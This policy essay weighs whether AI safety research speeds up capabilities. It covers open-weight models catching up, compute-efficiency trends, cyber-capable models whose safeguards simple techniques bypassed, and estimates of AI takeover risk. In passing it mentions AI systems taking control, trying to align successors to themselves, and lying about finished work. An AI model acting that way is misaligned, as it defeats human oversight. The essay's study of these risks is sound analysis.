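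The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The overall gap of four to seven months was down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports that the gap had stayed about the same.

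Public benchmarks may make followers look more capable than they are, because followers can tune their models to known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. If the true lag is nine months, a technique that gives a twofold gain closes a little over a third of it at the older pace, and a follower that looks close to the frontier is still well behind.

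### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Followers also catch up because each capability level gets cheaper to reach. MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year comes from combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, in four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 30, and list the models that reached it.
2. Keep each model that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list.
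3. Fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Its slope is the yearly fall at that score.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

The median slope gives 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights gives nearly 60x. Two Alibaba models provide a simple check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, which corresponds to about 47x a year.

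However, the yearly fall varies from about 6x at one score to 210x at another and 30,000x at a third. One critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, exaggerated the trend. The author reran the analysis without those models and got 16x and 44x. The critic then withdrew the objection about the two models but not the one about the spread.

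Benchmark tuning is a more damaging problem. If newer models have had more practice on the tests, they will seem to need less compute for the same ability. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with compute used for each answer. The author accepted benchmark tuning as an important limitation but thought longer reasoning mattered less, because the cost of a single task is usually small. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling only 5x to 10x a year, which also suggests a lower rate.

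After allowing for such problems, the author's best guess was 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2x and 200x. The critic forecast about 13x over the following year for one capability level, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

For a follower whose own compute stays fixed, these rates convert into time as follows:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Value of a twofold technique | Value of a 5% technique |
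|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 26 days |
| 16x | 3.0 months | 6 days |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 6 days |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 4 days |
| 200x | 1.6 months | 3 days |

Fast catch-up therefore makes any single paper less important to followers. If followers improve 60-fold a year, one that misses a technique worth a 5% improvement will reach the same level about four days later by other means.

### Other ways to catch up

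Those other means must have a large effect, because many followers have far less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. A tenfold compute disadvantage alone would put a follower 11 months behind at the older pace and more than seven at the faster pace. Yet the best open-weight models trail by three or four months on general benchmarks. Taken at face value, those lags mean that followers make up for a roughly three- to fivefold compute disadvantage in other ways. This estimate is rough because a company's total spending isn't the same as the compute in its best model, and benchmark tuning explains part of why the lags are so short.

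Distillation is probably the largest contributor. A follower has a stronger model generate many answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that this can improve efficiency several-fold across a broad set of tasks. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. Distillation can work with little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

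A threefold gain from distillation is worth about 160 days at the older pace. To get the same benefit from safety papers, a follower would need more than twenty, each with a new 5% gain, even if the gains compounded without overlap. Distillation can also partly replace the papers. If a safety technique makes a leader's model give clear, careful answers, a follower that trains on those answers gets part of the result without knowing the technique.

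Distillation works less well for smaller student models, though. On a difficult mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Leading companies can also keep their best models private, which prevents followers from distilling them. A published method has neither limit, so safety papers would matter more to followers if leading companies restricted access to their models.

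Followers can also learn a leader's methods from former employees, gossip or public clues. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But Epoch AI doubts that such copying favours followers much, because ideas and people also move to the leaders. Leaders read the academic literature, hire from universities, and pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does.

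Followers' own research also helps them catch up. DeepSeek invented a widely noticed way to cut the memory that attention needs, and a shortage of compute gives such companies a strong reason to look for savings. But testing ideas at scale takes compute, and Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google produced the largest innovations, including reasoning models.

As a result, the gap between leaders and followers opens and closes repeatedly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared open and closed models on a combined score. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, but by December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, which opened the gap again.

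### Safety methods inside followers' models

Chinese developers have openly used methods that began as safety research. Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2 describes training on people's preferences and "constitutional feedback", in which a model writes answers according to set principles. In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek credits Anthropic's constitutional method by name. DeepSeek had the model judge answers that no program could check, and said this significantly improved results in subjective evaluations. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 similarly describes having the model grade its own answers against written criteria.

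DeepSeek's later paper on R1 contains the clearest figures. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek added rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. Scores rose by about 25 and 17 points on two tests that measure how much a judge likes the answers, while mathematics and programming scores barely changed. This pattern resembles InstructGPT's, although the stage included other training that may explain some of the gains.

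DeepSeek's use of these methods produced only catch-up gains, because Anthropic had published its constitutional method two years before DeepSeek-V3 and leading laboratories already trained on preferences. None of the reported gains can be converted into days of progress, because no one has measured how much extra compute would have produced answers that people liked as much.

Safety research seems to have contributed less directly to followers' recent gains in harder skills. Moonshot AI attributes Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over Kimi K3 to far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The score on the company's internal test of long programming jobs rose from about 56% to 61%. Human-feedback training helped make reinforcement learning on language models routine, but by 2026 it is impossible to separate its influence on a particular model from that of later work.

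### The spread of dangerous abilities

The main worry about catch-up is that a dangerous ability reaches people whom its first developer would have refused. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had similar strengths five months after the announcement. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

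Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable of serious attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users of the browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read the files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

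The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI stresses that once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Defenders found the 10,000 vulnerabilities in at most about five and a half months, or at least about 60 a day. If a safety paper shortened their head start by a week, they would have found over 400 fewer by the time attackers had a comparable model. That is a real harm, though this estimate overstates it if defenders find the most serious flaws first or if fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. A technique that gives a twofold gain would remove more than half of a six-month head start.

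However, safety research is hard to blame in this case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. A safety paper could have made that training somewhat more efficient, but Z.ai's decision to train for the skill mattered far more.

Open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, and are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Once one capable model is free to download, a second adds much less danger, so most of the harm from a catch-up gain comes from making the first open release with a given ability happen sooner.

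### Whether a thinner lead makes leaders hurry

A leader can use part of its lead to be more cautious. With a lead of 93 days, it could delay a model by 60 days for extra testing and still release it first. If a safety paper gave its nearest follower a 5% gain, the lead would fall to 86 days, and the leader could still finish the testing and release first. Five such papers would cut the lead to about 57 days, and the leader would have to give up some of the testing or release second. A single technique that gave the follower a twofold gain would force that choice by itself.

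*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racers knowingly give up some safety for an advantage, and that racing would leave safety research less chance to succeed. The paper rejects the view that powerful AI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, but describes how that view could lead a leader to choose speed. On that view, the worst outcome for a country is to hold back while its rival races, so each races even though both would prefer that neither did.

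Their argument concerns countries and rests on reasoning and earlier theoretical models. It doesn't measure how much faster a company moves when its lead shrinks by a week or a month. The rush at Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT shows that competition can change companies' plans quickly, but a popular product caused that rush, and both companies were already near the frontier.

For a company such as Anthropic, the more pressing competitors are probably OpenAI and Google, which may be only weeks ahead or behind. A paper that teaches these companies nothing doesn't narrow the gaps between them. It could still matter politically if it helps Chinese companies catch up, because the leaders of American AI companies often cite China as a reason to move fast. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months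 behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Amodei's estimate, since he was describing hacking and the benchmarks were general tests, but such a release can change the perceived lead by months. Nobody deciding how fast to move would notice a change of one week from a safety paper.

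Catch-up can also affect the frontier by drawing customers away from leading companies. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. If customers switch, leading companies would have less revenue to spend on compute, which would slow them down. But they might also release stronger models sooner to justify their prices. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

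Catch-up gains can also advance the frontier more directly, through the followers' own ideas. A follower that has caught up can add its own innovation and overtake the leaders, or publish it for them to copy. A catch-up gain today may therefore become a small frontier gain later, though followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute will probably seldom overtake them.

### When followers gain less, or gain safety as well

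Techniques whose gain grows with scale do little for a developer with a small budget. Suppose a new method doubled a leader's effective compute, and its advantage grew with scale as steeply as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. A follower with a tenth of the compute would then gain only about 5% in effective compute, which is worth about a week of progress, whereas a doubling is worth more than three months. But the evidence for such strong scaling comes from a few pre-training methods. Nobody has shown that typical safety techniques scale this way, and distillation shows that some methods help followers more than leaders.

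Followers may also become safer when they adopt a safety technique. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues then found them easy to bypass.

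Independent tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 had mixed results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model's safeguards let it help build cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks.

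The safety benefit is more likely to last when users don't want to remove it. A user planning an attack has a reason to retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and AISI notes that this is often easy. But hardly anyone wants a model that deletes the wrong files, follows instructions hidden in a web page or lies about having finished a job. A paper that helps followers prevent these failures can make their models safer for years, even if it also brings them a week closer to the frontier.

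## How many days of acceleration a safety result is worth

Whether a safety result justifies five days of acceleration depends on what the result achieves and how much five days matter. In the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Hendrycks and Christiano argued about how to make this comparison.

### Ratio or trade-off

Hendrycks's underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but he recommends that researchers make decisions by a stricter standard, aiming for minimal side effects on general capabilities and measuring whether they succeed. He draws on a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an action right and how people should decide what to do. In his view, a good ratio makes research worthwhile, but researchers who estimate it for their own projects will often get it wrong because of uncertainty, competition, motivated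 reasoning and strong incentives to make models more capable.

Christiano rejects the ratio even as a goal. He would score research roughly as

safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. In his example, one project produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, and another produces 1 unit of safety and no capability. One unit of either takes similar labour to discover.

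| Project | Ratio | Christiano's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of safety, 1 of capability | 10 | 10 − X |
| 1 unit of safety, 0 of capability | unlimited | 1 |

Hendrycks's rule favours the smaller, cleaner project, while Christiano's favours the larger one unless a unit of capability does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good (X > 9).

The example is less damaging to Hendrycks's argument if there are many clean projects. Ten of them would produce 10 units of safety with no side effect, which is better than both options. Hendrycks thinks there are many, and lists transparency, anomaly detection, detecting hidden backdoors and most work on resisting deliberately misleading inputs.

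The ratio could also describe the whole field instead of a single project. If the field had produced 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capability, its ratio would be 0.100. The larger project would raise it to 0.110 and the cleaner one only to 0.101. On this reading, the larger project also serves Hendrycks's goal better, and only his stricter working rule conflicts with Christiano's choice.

The two disagree less about building more capable models to study their dangers sooner. Christiano leans against this, because the side effect is larger when people deliberately improve capabilities, and because researchers can usually wait until others have built the models. But he says that if safety researchers avoided all side effects indefinitely, they would never do the easiest useful work in many areas.

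### Putting a number on X

If safety progress means a lower probability of catastrophe, X is the number of percentage points of risk that each day of acceleration adds. Christiano gave no value. As an illustration, suppose that a year's delay would lower the risk by 5 points and that every day counts equally:

X = 5 / 365 ≈ 0.014 points per day

A paper that brings dangerous AI forward by 5 days then raises the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in 1,500. Its safety result has to lower the risk by more than that for the paper to reduce risk overall.

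*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, implies a far higher value. In its example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chance that AI irreversibly takes control is 75% at that speed, and would fall to around 40% if the government capped the risk each company could run. The cap could delay progress by up to about a year, which is how long the forecasters estimate China would need to catch up if American companies stopped.

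If a full year of delay explained the whole 35-point difference, X would be about 0.096 points per day, and 5 days would be worth 0.48 points. This probably overstates the effect of delay, because the cap would also encourage companies to choose safer but more expensive designs, pay for closer monitoring and withdraw a model that tried to align its successor to itself. If such measures accounted for half of the benefit, 5 days would be worth 0.24 points. But if the regime needed only six months of delay, each day would be worth twice as much. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives its percentages only as an example, so this value of X is also only illustrative.

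Many people put the risk much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The next table assumes that a year's delay removes a little under half of the risk, as in the AI Futures Project's example, whatever the starting risk.

| Risk at full speed | Reduction from a year's delay | Cost of 5 days |
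|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 points | 0.48 points |
| 25% | 12 points | 0.16 points |
| 10% | 4.7 points | 0.06 points |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.03 points |

The first illustration is therefore close to what someone who puts the risk at 10% might believe.

At any of these rates, the acceleration from an average safety paper adds very little risk. The earlier estimate of five minutes per paper adds about 0.00005 points at the lower X and 0.0003 at the higher. If 1,000 papers together lowered the risk by one point, the average paper would lower it by 0.001 points, which is about 20 times the added risk at the lower X and three times that at the higher. Three weeks of acceleration, which is plausible for human-feedback training as a whole, would add 0.3 points at the lower X and 2 points at the higher.

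A safety result's benefit is often harder to estimate than the acceleration it causes. Few authors could say whether their result lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.07 points or by 0.007.

### Why some days are worth more than others

If X is constant, a day in 2018 counts as much as a day shortly before dangerous AI arrives. Christiano thinks the earlier day mattered much less. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT's forward by a week did no major harm, because people in 2018 were doing so little each week to reduce the risk. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous and can show problems such as deception.

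The AI Futures Project also argues that extra time is most valuable late in the transition, because haste is more dangerous then and AI systems will be smart enough to help with alignment and governance. It therefore criticises fixed limits on research compute, which would add most of the extra time while capabilities are still relatively low.

Gan, an economist, built a model that shows what this depends on. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which reduces all later danger in proportion. The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. For a short pause,

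value of a month = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard from running existing AI. At the start of the AI Futures Project's scenario, Gan's figures give 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points per month, or 0.1 per day. This matches the higher X above but doesn't confirm it, because Gan fitted *m* to the same 75% and 40% and treated the regime as a simple 12-month pause.

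The formula also fits Christiano's view of 2018. Existing AI posed practically no hazard and almost all the hazard was still ahead, but *m* was tiny. If a month of safety work in 2018 produced a hundredth as much useful knowledge as in Gan's scenario, a day was worth about a hundredth as much.

Gan's model gives less support to the idea that the latest days are the most valuable. In the main scenario, a month-long pause is worth less the later it starts in the 18 months, and it becomes harmful shortly before month 16. By then the existing AI is dangerous to run, and new knowledge has little later hazard left to reduce. The best time for a year-long pause is the beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also stops applying to later models, the best time moves to month 9, but a pause then lowers the risk by 48 points, compared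 with 45 for a pause at the beginning.

Even a paper from 2018 could take away valuable days before dangerous AI arrives, if its effect lasted. If others rediscover the technique before then, the arrival date hardly changes, and safety researchers have had slightly better models to study in the meantime. If nobody does, dangerous AI arrives 5 days early. Experiments that need advanced models also move forward by 5 days, so researchers still have as long with each generation of models. But laws, secure data centres and the training of new researchers depend partly on calendar time, and they would have 5 fewer days to progress. The low value Christiano puts on a week in 2018 therefore seems about right for experiments but too low for institutions.

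Authors can now rely less on others soon finding the same technique. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the transition they forecast, so a technique that others would need a year to find could still be giving developers a lead when the transition begins.

The harm from a catch-up gain depends on how the leaders would use their lead. If the United States planned to use its whole one-year lead for caution, a paper that brought Chinese developers 5 days closer would remove 5 days of caution, each worth up to 0.1 points. If American companies were going to move at full speed anyway, the paper would remove none.

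### The case for a higher burden of proof

Conjecture considers speeding up public progress obviously bad for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. It compares this to stealing, which most people accept may sometimes be necessary, but only on much stronger evidence than usual. By that standard, the case for advancing capabilities has to be overwhelming, so a narrowly favourable calculation, or even a convincing argument, isn't enough.

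Part of the reason is that capability work has stronger incentives behind it, which make convenient arguments for it easier to find. For example, an author who hopes for a widely cited paper might estimate its safety benefit at twice the true value and its acceleration at a fifth. If the benefit then looks five times as large as the harm from acceleration, the paper actually does twice as much harm as good. To allow for errors of that size, the author would have to require an apparent benefit of more than ten times the apparent harm. A higher burden of proof can therefore fit into Christiano's rule as a multiplier on X.

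Conjecture also worries that one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement. If ten groups independently consider a harmful project and each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will go ahead.

These arguments apply most strongly to people who deliberately advance capabilities to help alignment, the group Conjecture mainly criticised. A researcher who notices a small, unplanned gain on one benchmark has less to rationalise. But Hendrycks wants a strict rule for ordinary safety research too, because if every researcher may pursue capabilities they expect to reduce risk later, the line between safety and capability research soon disappears. A rule against measurable side effects is also easier to check than anyone's estimate of X. Hendrycks concedes, however, that he may be particularly risk-averse.

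He doesn't extend the rule to every indirect effect. Safer products attract customers, and even talking about catastrophic risk may attract investment, but he thinks giving up safety work or keeping it secret for those reasons would be self-defeating.

A participant in the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought that publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, and the chance of human extinction by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. If progress were 10% faster, a capability level ten years away would arrive about 11 months sooner. This is over ten times the acceleration that Christiano expects from all safety research combined, so the estimate holds only if safety papers are unusually valuable or the norms also affect other research. Spread over those 11 months, the participant's risk figures imply an X of only 0.0003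 to 0.003 percentage points per day, so the argument for caution here depends on the acceleration being large.

### What caution costs

Christiano's main complaint was that he had not seen reasonable rough calculations from the safety community that justified so much emphasis on side effects. He is generally reluctant to let the ends justify the means, but thinks most good arguments for fixed moral rules don't apply here. When a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said human-feedback research was harmful on balance if it had sped up capabilities, he replied that most things, including LessWrong, have some negative effects, and that people must compare these numerically with the positive ones.

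The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar objection in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* He thought publishing almost all such work was straightforwardly good, and suspected that opponents were following a moral rule more than estimating the impact. He was sceptical of inventing new moral rules for such complex decisions.

Nanda worried more about paralysis. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a large field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities. He was willing to check for direct effects on capabilities, but thought tracing every indirect effect was too hard and would stop people from doing important work. He saw this paralysis most in newcomers without a mentor, whose first projects are very unlikely to advance capabilities.

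Abandoning a safety project that would have lowered the risk by 0.2 points does as much harm as 15 days of acceleration at the lower X, or two days at the higher X.

Secrecy is less drastic than abandoning a project, but it also has a cost. Soares would have interpretability researchers share results freely among themselves and keep them from everyone else. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing risky results first to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. They acknowledge that wide publication brings in newcomers, criticism and collaborators, which private circulation largely gives up. The choice can depend on X, as in this invented example:

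| Option | Reduction in risk | Acceleration | Net benefit at the lower X | Net benefit at the higher X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0.20 points | 5 days | 0.13 points | −0.28 points |
| Share privately | 0.12 points | half a day | 0.11 points | 0.07 points |

Private sharing is better once X exceeds about 0.018 points per day, only slightly more than the lower value. Two careful authors who disagree modestly about the risk could therefore make opposite decisions about the same paper.

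A high X doesn't always favour secrecy, though. For the period after AI automates software engineering, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. The group assumes that this research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research. It accepts this partly because publication removes a company's reason to disguise capability research as safety work, since competitors would get the results too. But the plan also reserves 70% of compute for customers, which leaves only 5% for capability research. Without that limit, companies could put far more compute into using what they learned from the safety papers.
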